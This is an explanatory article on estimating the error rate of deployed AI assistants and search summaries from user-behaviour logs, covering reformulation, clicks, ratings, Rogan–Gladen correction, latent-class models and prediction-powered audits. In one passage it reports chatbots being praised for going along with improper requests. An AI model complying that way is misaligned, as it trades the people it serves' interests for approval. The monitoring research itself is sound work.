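# Detecting wrong or outdated AI answers from user behaviour

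## How a wrong answer becomes a trace in the logs

Search engines, chatbots and customer-service assistants answer questions directly, and some of their answers are wrong or out of date. The companies that run these systems seldom check individual answers, but they do keep time-stamped logs of what each person typed, clicked and did next. Researchers first used these logs to improve the ranking of web pages, and have since applied the same idea to voice assistants, chatbots and support desks. The aim here is to estimate from the logs how often the answers are wrong.

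AI answers are rarely checked, partly because there are so many of them. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes a test of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Oumi, an AI startup, ran 4,326 searches and found 91% of the summaries accurate in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so by Oumi's analysis the remaining errors come to tens of millions an hour. Oumi had to mark the answers with its own AI, which can also make mistakes. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble what people search for. Even a sound test would cover only its own questions, and there is no answer key for live searches.

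*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same difficulty, which came up in workshops with federal agencies and outside experts. A label is a verdict from a person or an official record on whether an answer is right or wrong. The report cites research that describes correct labels for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". One workshop participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale.

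Operators have plenty of data on user behaviour. Some of it is explicit feedback, a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a star score. Users rarely give it, and a workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that pop-up surveys tend to reach only unhappy users. The rest consists of implicit signals, such as rewording a question or leaving. Users don't mean these actions as ratings, but an analyst infers the quality of the answer from them.

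### A shop that shortened its returns period

Suppose an online shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 March, but nobody updates the help page that its support assistant uses to answer questions. A customer who asks in mid-March how long they have to return a pair of shoes still gets the answer "30 days". The reply is clear and plausible, and the customer leaves satisfied. A customer who keeps the shoes, or returns them within two weeks, never learns of the error. Most who do learn of it find out when the shop refuses a return.

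This answer is stale, because the same text was correct in February and became false on 1 March. An answer can also be wrong from the start, as when the assistant cites a restocking fee that the shop has never charged. Correct answers can annoy people too. "You can return items within the period in our terms" is unhelpful to a customer who wanted the number of days. "You had 14 days, and 20 have passed" is helpful, but the customer may be annoyed to learn that it is too late to return the item.

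The last of these may well get a thumbs-down, while the stale "30 days" may get a thank-you. Satisfaction, the user's own approval of an answer, is therefore different from correctness, and behaviour usually reflects satisfaction more closely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two large public collections of chatbot logs and found users praising a model for going along with improper requests. An analyst who counted that praise as a sign of good answers would be rating bad answers as good.

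### Five links between the error and the estimate

Every method of this kind relies on the same sequence of steps. The answer is wrong, the user notices, the user does something about it, the system logs the action, and a person or program reads the logged action as a sign of error. If any step fails, the error leaves no usable evidence.

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's customers read the wrong 30-day answer in March. Of these, 850 keep what they bought and 90 return it within 14 days. The other 60 try to return something between day 15 and day 30, and the shop refuses. Forty of them argue with staff by phone or at the counter, and 20 go back to the assistant. Its log then holds traces of only 20 of the 1,000 wrong answers, all of them at least two weeks late.

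*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a real case much like this. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the airline's policy ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked a flight that same day, 11 November 2022. He also telephoned the airline about the discount, but the call did not correct the error, and there is no evidence that it covered late applications. He applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. On 5 February he sent a screenshot of the chat. Three days later, 89 days after the original answer, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In the chat log alone, the visit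 would probably have looked like a success, with a question, a reply and a booking within hours.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), chatbots still fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers are leaving businesses with the cost.

A user's failure to notice a wrong answer is the hardest failure to detect, because people ask about what they do not know. Moffatt's chatbot reply even linked to the page that contradicted it, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should double-check one part of a company's website against another. Luck can help users notice an error. The Star reports that Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the AI summary replied that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi had just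 seen a news story about it, and a newspaper headline about the death appeared directly below the summary. A user without those two clues would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

Users who doubt an answer may leave no sign of it in the logs, so the absence of such signs is weak evidence that the answer was right. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. When the output was a finished product, such as a document or a piece of code, users visibly checked facts less often, by 3.7 percentage points, and were also less likely to point out missing context. Polished work may make people less careful, or they may have tested the code elsewhere or compared a claim with what they already knew. Anthropic acknowledges that its method would miss both kinds of checking.

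Logging also fails for more mundane reasons. Moffatt complained by email, so a program that read only chat transcripts would have missed his complaint. Rao and colleagues found that large systems scatter their records across separate components, which makes it hard to reconstruct one user's interactions. They also note that employees sometimes use personal accounts to ask AI services work questions, and the employer has no log of those conversations.

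Treating clicks as approval can lead to misjudging both right and wrong answers. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (Shou, Bo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a commercial search engine. People who asked for a child's normal body temperature got a passage that answered the question, and did not click on it. People who asked for an adult's got the same passage about children, and clicked through to its source, presumably to look for the right figure.

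The text of users' messages is no easier to interpret. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. One user received advice about a search function, then typed a line of code on a different point. A GPT-based classifier that saw both messages labelled the change of subject as dissatisfaction, though the user had reported none. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the simpler task of picking out messages that contained any feedback, good or bad. It found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it picked were correct.

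### The main signals

*A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists behaviours that can indicate dissatisfaction with a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa. Users may stop the assistant, talk over it, leave halfway, begin the next request with "no" or "I said", sound frustrated, or rephrase. Search engines can also use clicks, and customer service can also use requests for a person and repeat contacts. The table gives the usual interpretation of each signal and one harmless cause.

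| Signal | Usual reading | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reformulation: asking again in other words | The answer missed the question | The user has thought of a narrower question |
| Correction: "no, I said..." | The answer was wrong | The user is mistaken, or misspoke the first time |
| Interrupting or stopping the reply | The reply was off track | The user already has what they need |
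| Abandonment: leaving without a click or further question | The user gave up | The answer was enough |
| Clicking on other results | The answer did not satisfy | The user wants more detail |
| Escalation: transfer to a person | The assistant failed | Only staff can carry out the request |
| Repeat contact about the same issue | The first answer did not solve it | The customer wants news of a pending refund |
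| Thumbs-down (explicit feedback) | The answer was bad | The answer was correct and unwelcome |

Park and colleagues also count evidence from the system itself, such as a reply of "I don't know that one", a missing reply, or low confidence from one of the underlying models. These clues are easy to collect and useful for failures that the system can detect. They would not help the shop, whose assistant gives its 30-day answer without any of these signs.

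### Three degrees of "no labels"

Methods that work "without labelled evaluation" differ in how much checking they do without, and the phrase covers three situations.

Some methods use no labels. The analyst decides in advance what a behaviour means, for instance that a reworded question is treated as a failure, and then counts how often it occurs. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) also does without real users. It uses DialoGPT, a conversational language model, in place of the user, and measures how likely the model is to follow a given reply with "Wow!" or with a complaint. Scores of this type can show that one week looks worse than another, but on their own they cannot show how many answers were wrong, because they are not tied to known errors.

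Others use a single calibration sample. People check a limited set of answers once, and the analyst works out how behaviour relates to their verdicts, then applies that relation to all the other answers. Shou and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 18,000 pairs of questions and passages, and took the majority verdict on whether the passage answered the question. They trained a model to predict that verdict from behaviour and used it to label millions of further pairs. A relation fitted in January may no longer hold in June if the page has been redesigned or different people are using it. Park and colleagues warn that the guidelines given to annotators may also be outdated, in the way that a reviewer at the shop with an old policy sheet would mark "30 days" as correct.

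Regular small audits guard against the first of these problems. Staff check a few answers every week, and a cheaper method covers the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many from an AI labeller, and raises an alarm when errors increase. In one trial, a question-answering model began receiving harder questions at a chosen moment. The combined method shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate AI labellers gave tighter estimates. In principle, a behavioural signal could replace the AI labeller. Even an audit alone would serve the shop well. If one question in 20 concerns returns, checking a random 50 answers a week against the current policy has a 92% chance of covering at least one answer about returns.

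### Measuring how good a signal is

To judge a signal, researchers compare it with labels on a sample of answers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop's staff check 1,000 of the assistant's answers on all subjects and find 100 wrong or outdated. They then look up which of the 1,000 answers customers disputed or responded to by rewording their question.

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
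|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or stale | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Correct | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of answers that are wrong, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of signals that point to a real error, here 30 of 75, or 40%. Recall is the share of errors that the signal catches, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Recall equals the reaction rate, which is the probability that a wrong answer triggers the signal. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a correct answer triggers it, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The number of signals is not a fixed fraction of the number of errors, so an estimate of the error rate has to correct for both the reaction rate and the false-alarm rate.

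Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the signal sorts correctly, overstates how good a signal is when errors are rare. Accuracy here is 88.5%, but a rule that never flagged anything would score 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the recall (30%) with the share of correct answers that stay unflagged (95%). The result is 62.5%, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

Many detectors produce a graded score instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Chance is again 50%. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy. Shou and colleagues obtained an AUC of 58% from clicks on the answer's source alone, barely better than guessing, and 74% from a model that combined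 14 measures of behaviour.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. If the shop fixed most of its errors, so that only 100 answers in 10,000 were wrong, and customers reacted as before, the signal would flag 30 wrong answers and 495 correct ones. Precision would fall from 40% to under 6%. Precision measured on one system is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different error rate.

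The same caution applies to the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that Saito and colleagues use. It is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and blind guessing scores the base rate instead of 50%. In their data, 17.8% of 824 user messages followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. The best detector scored about 33%, some 15 points above chance. The labels record only dissatisfaction, so this score doesn't show how well the detector finds wrong answers.

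## Estimating an error rate from a signal rate

When the shop's staff checked 1,000 answers, they found 100 wrong or outdated ones, but only 75 answers had drawn a signal. An operator who knows the signal's reaction rate and false-alarm rate can estimate the number of errors from the number of signals.

Let e stand for the error rate, s for the reaction rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The signal rate, r, is the share of all answers that draw a signal. Wrong answers make up a share e of the total, and a share s of them draw a signal, so they contribute e·s. Correct answers make up the remaining 1 − e and contribute (1 − e)·f. Together:

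r = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = e·(s − f), and therefore:

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

With the shop's figures this is (7.5% − 5%) / (30% − 5%), or 10%, which matches the staff's count.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen described it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and the formula for e is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to a language model's failure rate, where the signal comes from an AI judge, a second language model that marks the first one's answers.

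The formula has no solution when s equals f, because wrong and correct answers then draw signals equally often and the signal rate is the same whatever the error rate. When s and f are close, the estimate is unstable. The difference s − f is also called Youden's J, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that calibration mistakes grow in proportion to 1/J. A signal rate that is one percentage point too high moves the estimate by about three points if J is 32 points, and by 20 points if J is five points.

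The formula can give impossible results. A signal rate below f produces a negative estimate of the error rate, and one above s produces an estimate over 100%. When this happens, either chance skewed the sample or the values of s and f are wrong for this population.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how uncertain a corrected figure can be. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3.7 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which the researchers estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.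 Operators whose AI makes few errors face the same difficulty, because most of their signals come from correct answers.

### When users start to react differently

Suppose the shop now counts a broader signal, any reworded question or complaint in the same session. The true error rate is 10%, s is 40% and f is 8%. Among 1,000 answers, the 100 wrong ones draw 40 signals and the 900 correct ones draw 72, so the signal rate is 11.2%. Only 40 of the 112 flagged answers, about 36%, are wrong, but the formula still returns exactly 10%.

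It does so only while s and f keep their old values. The table shows what happens if the shop goes on using 40% and 8% after something has changed.

| What has changed | True s | True f | Signal rate | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 8% | 11.2% | 10% | 10% |
| Answers are more persuasive | 20% | 8% | 9.2% | 3.75% | 10% |
| The interface invites follow-up questions | 40% | 12% | 14.8% | about 21% | 10% |
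| Outdated answers double the number of errors | 25% | 8% | 11.4% | about 11% | 20% |

More persuasive answers would look like a large improvement, although just as many are wrong. The new interface would look much worse. The last row assumes that outdated answers are so plausible that only 10% of them draw a signal, which lowers the average reaction rate to 25%. As a result, the signal rate barely changes even though the number of errors doubles.

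Error rates do shift like this in practice, at least for AI judges. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), one AI rater's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on which prompt had produced the text it was rating. Fiedler tested a judge on biology answers from two language models and found a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one such comparison, using the same calibration for both models made the more accurate model appear worse. Randomly assigning users to two versions of a system would not remove this problem if one version is more persuasive.

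Researchers often have to assume that these rates are stable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how often two peer reviews of a paper raise similar points. The calibration set contained no pairs of human reviews, so the researchers assumed that the judge's error rates also applied to such pairs, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption".

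### One number and three unknowns

Without a calibration, the operator knows only the signal rate r, not the error rate e, the share of wrong answers that draw a signal (s) or the share of correct answers that draw one (f). Even if s were known to be 40%, a signal rate of 11.2% would fit an error rate of 28% (if f were 0%), 20% (if f were 4%), 10% (if f were 8%) or 4% (if f were 10%). A longer log would give a more precise estimate of r but wouldn't help the operator tell which of these error rates is right.

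Adding more signals does not help by itself. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies panels of AI judges whose mistakes may be related in any way. It proves that without outside information about the judges' accuracy, every rate from 0 to 100% fits the data, however many judges agree. But that information can be approximate. If the shop knows only that s is at least 40% and f at most 8%, the paper's bounds put the error rate between 3.5% and 28%. The low end assumes that every wrong answer draws a signal, and the high end assumes that no correct answer does.

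Ratings have the same problem. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons supply two numbers, but there are three unknowns: the share of good answers, the rate at which satisfied users click and the rate at which dissatisfied users click. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated such clicks on 10,232 chatbot answers, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for their true quality. About 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the ratings were positive, because the simulated users rated more often when dissatisfied. Statistical models with vague assumptions about who clicks gave estimates of the share of good answers that were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

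A model with more definite assumptions came within eight points, but the simulation's design gave it an advantage. The researchers centred their assumption about satisfied users on a click rate of 7%, which is also the average of the range from which the simulation drew that rate. They also assumed that dissatisfied users click about two and a half times as often. They defend assumptions of this kind for systems that give good answers 30% to 70% of the time, but many systems do better. If thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by two to one and 90% of the answers are good, dissatisfied users must be clicking 18 times as often as satisfied ones, far more than the model assumes.

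### Several signals and no labels

Medical statisticians use latent-class methods to estimate error rates without knowing the truth. These methods require several tests and an assumption about how the tests' mistakes are related. They treat "wrong" and "correct" as two hidden groups and infer them from the pattern of results.

The idea is easiest to see with two signals, each with the rates from the worked example. Each appears on 11.2% of answers, so by chance both would appear on about 1.3%. In fact both appear on 2.2%, because they cluster on the wrong answers. If wrong answers are the only reason for the clustering, its size is:

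share with both signals − r₁·r₂ = e·(1 − e)·(s₁ − f₁)·(s₂ − f₂)

The overlap therefore contains information about e. Two signals still leave too many unknowns, but Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that three are enough. Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight patterns, and because the shares of these patterns add up to 100%, seven of the shares are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, the error rate and each signal's s and f.

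Hui and Walter's *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980) showed that two tests are enough if the analyst applies both to two populations with different disease rates. The shop could use questions about returns and questions about delivery as its two populations. Each group supplies three free numbers, and the resulting six match the six unknowns, which are the error rate in each group and the values of s and f for each signal. The method assumes that customers react in the same way to errors about returns and errors about delivery, which is doubtful if a refused refund is easier to notice than a late parcel. Lewis and Torgerson add that the method can perform very poorly when the two populations have similar rates.

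The best-known algorithm comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were concerned with mistakes in patient records. Applied to user signals, it runs as follows:

1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being wrong, for instance a higher one the more signals it drew.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to estimate e, and s and f for each signal.
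3. Use the new estimates to recalculate each answer's probability of being wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The analyst also has to assume that signals are more common after wrong answers than after correct ones. Otherwise the data fit equally well with the two groups swapped.

All of this assumes conditional independence, which means that wrong answers that draw one signal are no more likely than other wrong answers to draw another, and the same holds among correct answers. User signals break this condition because they all depend on whether the customer notices the error. A customer who notices may reword the question, complain about the answer and ask for a person, while one who doesn't has no reason to do any of these. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes a medical parallel, in which the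 sensitivity of every test depends on how severe the disease is.

A small change to the worked example shows how badly this can bias the estimate. Suppose customers notice half of the wrong answers, and each of three signals follows a noticed error 72% of the time and anything else (a correct answer or an unnoticed error) 8% of the time. Each signal then follows 40% of wrong answers, the average of 72% and 8%, so taken alone it looks exactly as before. But a latent-class model of the three signals together separates noticed errors from everything else, and it fits perfectly. It puts the error rate at 5%, half the true figure, and the reaction rate at 72% instead of 40%. A longer log makes the wrong estimate look more certain, and no test of the model's fit can reveal the mistake.

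For the same reason, diagnostic tests that share mistakes look more accurate than they are, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes. However, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. That finding is about test accuracy and may not hold for error rates. Here the raw signal rate of 11.2% happens to be much closer to the true error rate than the model's estimate of 5%.

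An analyst can add terms for the correlation between signals, but each term is another unknown, and estimating it requires more signals or more populations. AI judges don't depend on customers noticing errors, but their mistakes also overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

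### Checking a small random sample

A reviewer who has the current returns policy can recognise a wrong answer whether or not the customer did. Suppose the shop's staff check 500 answers drawn at random from the month's log and find 50 wrong, the number expected on average. Signals followed 20 of the 50 wrong answers and 36 of the 450 correct ones, 56 in all.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines such an audit sample with the full log. It starts from the signal rate in the log and corrects it by the gap between errors and signals in the audit:

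estimated error rate = signal rate in the log + (error rate in the audit − signal rate in the audit)

This gives 11.2% + (10% − 11.2%) = 10%. A fresh audit also corrects the estimate in both of the earlier failure cases. After answers become more persuasive, the logged signal rate is 9.2% and there are 46 signals among the 500 audited answers, so the estimate is 9.2% + (10% − 9.2%) = 10%. After the interface change, it is 14.8% + (10% − 14.8%) = 10%. The calculation doesn't require knowing s or f.

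The staff could also have skipped the signals and counted the errors in the audit, which gives 10% directly. The signals are worth using only if they make the estimate more precise, and weak ones can make it less so. A refinement, PPI++, therefore scales their influence by a factor λ:

estimated error rate = error rate in the audit + λ × (signal rate in the log − signal rate in the audit)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the signals, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best value depends on how closely signals track errors, and is about 0.29 in this example. The standard errors below assume 500 checked answers and a very long log. They follow from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

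| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Counting errors in the audit | 1.34 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with s and f from the audit | 4.20 points |
| PPI | 1.62 points |
| PPI++ | 1.28 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worst, with about ten times the variance of simple counting. The gain from PPI++ is small, equal to checking about 50 more answers, but it would be larger with a more accurate signal. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried the method on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants that experts had already marked as risky or safe. An AI judge marked 65.5% of them as risky, while the experts marked 52.5%. Despite the judge's bias, combining it with 100 expert labels gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels alone. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), combining several predictors made the intervals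 about 20% narrower on average than using labels alone.

The Rogan–Gladen formula has the advantage that it can work with an old audit, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose the shop audits in January, when 10% of answers are wrong, and by June the figure has risen to 20% while s and f have stayed the same. June's signal rate is 14.4%. From this, Rogan–Gladen correctly estimates an error rate of 20%, while PPI with January's audit estimates 13.2%. If s or f has changed, neither estimate can be trusted. Lee and colleagues also found that on a large set of human preference votes, none of the seven AI judges they tested was accurate enough for the formula to improve on human labels alone.

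PPI requires a random audit sample from the same answers whose error rate it estimates. With such a sample, a poor signal makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with AI judges that all failed together on about 8% of the items, and the method's guarantees held.

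Many audits are not random, because staff look at complaints first. Checking only flagged answers would give the shop an error rate of 36% and miss the 60 of every 100 errors that are among the unflagged answers. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends sampling from both groups and notes that the missed errors are hard to measure, since a random sample of unflagged cases is mostly correct. The shop could check flagged answers at a higher rate, as long as it then weights the two groups by their true sizes. In *Validating the Comparison*, one AI rater's precision under one condition was 67% in an audit of hard cases and 96% in a representative audit.

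An operator who tests for a problem every week at the usual 5% level will eventually get a false alarm. Merad and colleagues use wider bounds that keep the total risk of a false alarm low however long the monitoring continues. They recommend at least 50 labels per batch, which is the number the shop's weekly check provides. With 50 labels, the standard error for a single week is about four percentage points, so only a large jump in errors would show up quickly.

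### Finding the individual wrong answers

Even with an accurate error rate, the shop does not know which answers to correct. False alarms and missed errors cancel out in the total, but they still affect individual customers. In the worked example, an answer that draws a signal has a 36% chance of being wrong, and one that draws none still has a 7% chance.

The difference can matter a great deal to the people affected. Lewis and Torgerson describe a farm in an English district where bovine tuberculosis is rare, and estimate that just under 1% of the herd is infected. A blood test detects 91% of infected cattle and clears 96.5% of healthy ones, but an animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of having the disease.

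Signals are more useful for deciding where to look for errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations of Pali texts by risk, and a panel of AI judges then graded 3,000 of them. Among the 500 ranked riskiest, 28% had major errors, against an estimated 2.9% in the whole collection. A reviewer who starts with those 500 will find major errors almost ten times as fast as one who picks at random, but will greatly overestimate the collection's error rate if they assume it is also 28%.

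The shared cause that spoils latent-class estimates does less harm here. If customers notice half the errors, as in the example above, an answer with two of the signals has an 82% chance of being wrong, compared with 74% if the signals were independent. But unnoticed errors get these signals only as often as correct answers do, so no ranking based on the signals can bring them to the top, and the staff will find them only by checking answers that nobody complained about.

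## Repeated and reworded questions

A customer asks a shop's AI assistant "returns period shoes" and, a minute later, "how many days do I have to send shoes back". The second question suggests that the first answer did not help. This signal requires no extra effort from the user and appears in any log of questions, but the log does not mark which questions repeat or reword an earlier one. An analyst has to find them and then work out how often they mean that the earlier answer failed.

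### Recognising another attempt

Most methods begin by cutting each user's history into sessions. Web search researchers commonly end a session after 30 minutes without activity. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) tested a half-hour limit on five weeks of queries to Cornell University's library search, which the researchers sorted by hand into chains with a single aim. Two queries from the same internet address within half an hour belonged to the same chain 91.6% of the time. A trained classifier that also compared the wording and the results reached 96.5%, but the researchers decided that the improvement did not justify the extra computation. Time alone is less reliable on a general search engine, where people search for unrelated things within the same half hour.

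Analysts therefore also compare the wording. Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond Clicks*, describe a rule for a commercial search engine. It counts the words that two queries share, allowing for small spelling differences, and divides by the length of the longer query. If the result is at least 35% and the queries are no more than five minutes apart, the later one counts as a reformulation. Its labels matched those of human judges on 77.1% of query pairs.

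Queries can share most of their words and still ask for different things, as "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" do with four of their five words. The researchers therefore split queries into phrases, using statistics on which words tend to occur together. With "new york city" as a single phrase, the two queries share only half of their content. People also reword questions with synonyms, so the researchers matched words of related meaning using WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. A classifier that combined these phrase comparisons with timing and the overlap in search results agreed with the judges 85.8% of the time. Adding letter-by-letter and word-by-word comparisons raised this to 87.2%.

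Chat messages are often longer than search queries, and people tend to repeat only part of them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses a rule for chats that combines three measures. The first compares two messages character by character. The second, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words they share by the number of different words across both. The third, containment, is the share of the shorter message's words that also appear in the longer one. If a customer types "refund shoes" and then "refund for shoes worn once", the Jaccard similarity is 50% (two words of four, ignoring "for") and containment is 100%. High containment can mean that a user is repeating a short question with more detail, but it can also mean that the user liked the answer and has thought of a narrower question.

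Some users repeat a prompt without rewording it. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examined about 100,000 requests to a tool that edits code on instruction. In roughly 7% of them, the developer repeated a prompt exactly within ten minutes, and a few did so up to 13 times. A developer who had received a good edit would probably have moved on to the next task. In web search, an identical query may only mean that someone refreshed the page, and *Beyond Clicks* left pairs of identical queries out of its tests.

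AI agents also reword queries. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which covers more than 14 million search requests, describes how agents retry, broaden and narrow their searches. An operator who wants to learn from human behaviour has to filter out this traffic first.

### The five-minute rule

The main claim of *Beyond Clicks* is that a similar query within about five minutes indicates dissatisfaction with the earlier results. The researchers began with a week of unlabelled logs. They counted two consecutive queries as overlapping if they shared any word other than very common ones such as "the". For each group of pairs, they calculated how often users had clicked on a result of the earlier query. The table gives these click rates relative to the average for all pairs.

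| Time until the next query | All pairs | No shared word | Shared word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | average | +11% | −21% |
| More than five minutes | +25% | +24% | +29% |
| Five minutes or less | −29% | −17% | −39% |

Users who came back quickly with an overlapping query had clicked 39% less often than average, while those who came back with one after a longer pause had clicked more often than average. The contrast was sharper for clicks that kept the user away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds, which researchers often take as a sign of satisfaction. These long clicks were 30% rarer than average when the overlapping query came quickly and 40% more common when it came later. Someone who searches for "christmas crafts for kids", reads for a while and then searches for "easy snowman christmas crafts" was probably happy with the first results.

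This only shows that two signals agree, and a missing click does not prove that a search failed. For a stricter test, the researchers had at least three annotators examine each of about 6,000 query pairs. The annotators saw the results pages, clicks and surrounding queries, and judged whether the earlier query had satisfied the user. The next table restates the results as a reaction rate and a false-alarm rate, here for dissatisfaction instead of error.

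| How the method recognises a satisfied user | Accuracy | Dissatisfied users caught | Satisfied users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any click | 38.9% | 21.5% | 35.8% |
| A click of at least 30 seconds | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.1% |
| A click of at least 50 seconds | 60.6% | 72.3% | 56.5% |
| No reformulation | 79.2% | 68.4% | 2.8% |
| No reformulation, and any click | 73.2% | 80.6% | 37.6% |
| Classifier trained on both signals | 84.2% | 86.0% | 18.8% |

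Clicks were a very poor predictor of satisfaction. Dissatisfied users were more likely to have clicked on something than satisfied ones, presumably because many results looked better in the list than they turned out to be. Judging by the published figures, about 60% of the queries in the test were unsatisfying, so a program that always predicted dissatisfaction would have matched the best of the click rules. Reformulation identified over two-thirds of the dissatisfied users and hardly ever flagged a satisfied one. Also requiring a click before counting a user as satisfied made the predictions worse overall, because it classed as dissatisfied everyone who had read the answer on the results page without clicking a link.

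The trained classifier was the most accurate, but it would be little better than reformulation alone for estimating a total, because the gap between its reaction rate and false-alarm rate is 67 percentage points, compared with 66 for reformulation alone.

These figures probably overstate how well reformulation predicts failure. The annotators saw the user's next query before they judged the previous one, and a rewording would itself have suggested a failure. They also judged satisfaction, so a user who was satisfied with a false answer counts as a success. The test covers only queries that were followed by another query, which were 67% of those in the week of logs.

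Other data in the same paper suggest that about half of failed searches contain no rewording for any method to find. The data come from an earlier study in which 218 people rated their own searches as they finished them. Of the 1,025 failed searches with up to five queries, 521 consisted of a single query. The success rate fell from 90% for searches with one query to 71% for those with five, so most long searches still succeeded. In failed searches, consecutive queries were more similar and followed more quickly, after 73 seconds on average compared with 91 in successful ones. Successful searchers often took a new term from a page they had read and used it in their next query.

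*Beyond Clicks* also gives examples where the simple rule fails. Someone who types "how tall is" followed by one celebrity's name after another produces a rapid series of overlapping queries. If the search engine shows each height on the results page, this person is satisfied every time and never needs to click. A method that compares phrases can detect that the names differ, but it would not detect a wrong height, because a user who believes it also goes on to the next celebrity.

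A click can also wrongly suggest that a user is satisfied. One user searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked on a page about a 2010 accident and stayed for 36 seconds, which passes the usual 30-second test for satisfaction. The user then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota" and opened a July 2012 report of an accident that had happened the day before the searches. That report had not been among the first 20 results for the original query. Only the rewording suggests that the search engine had returned outdated results.

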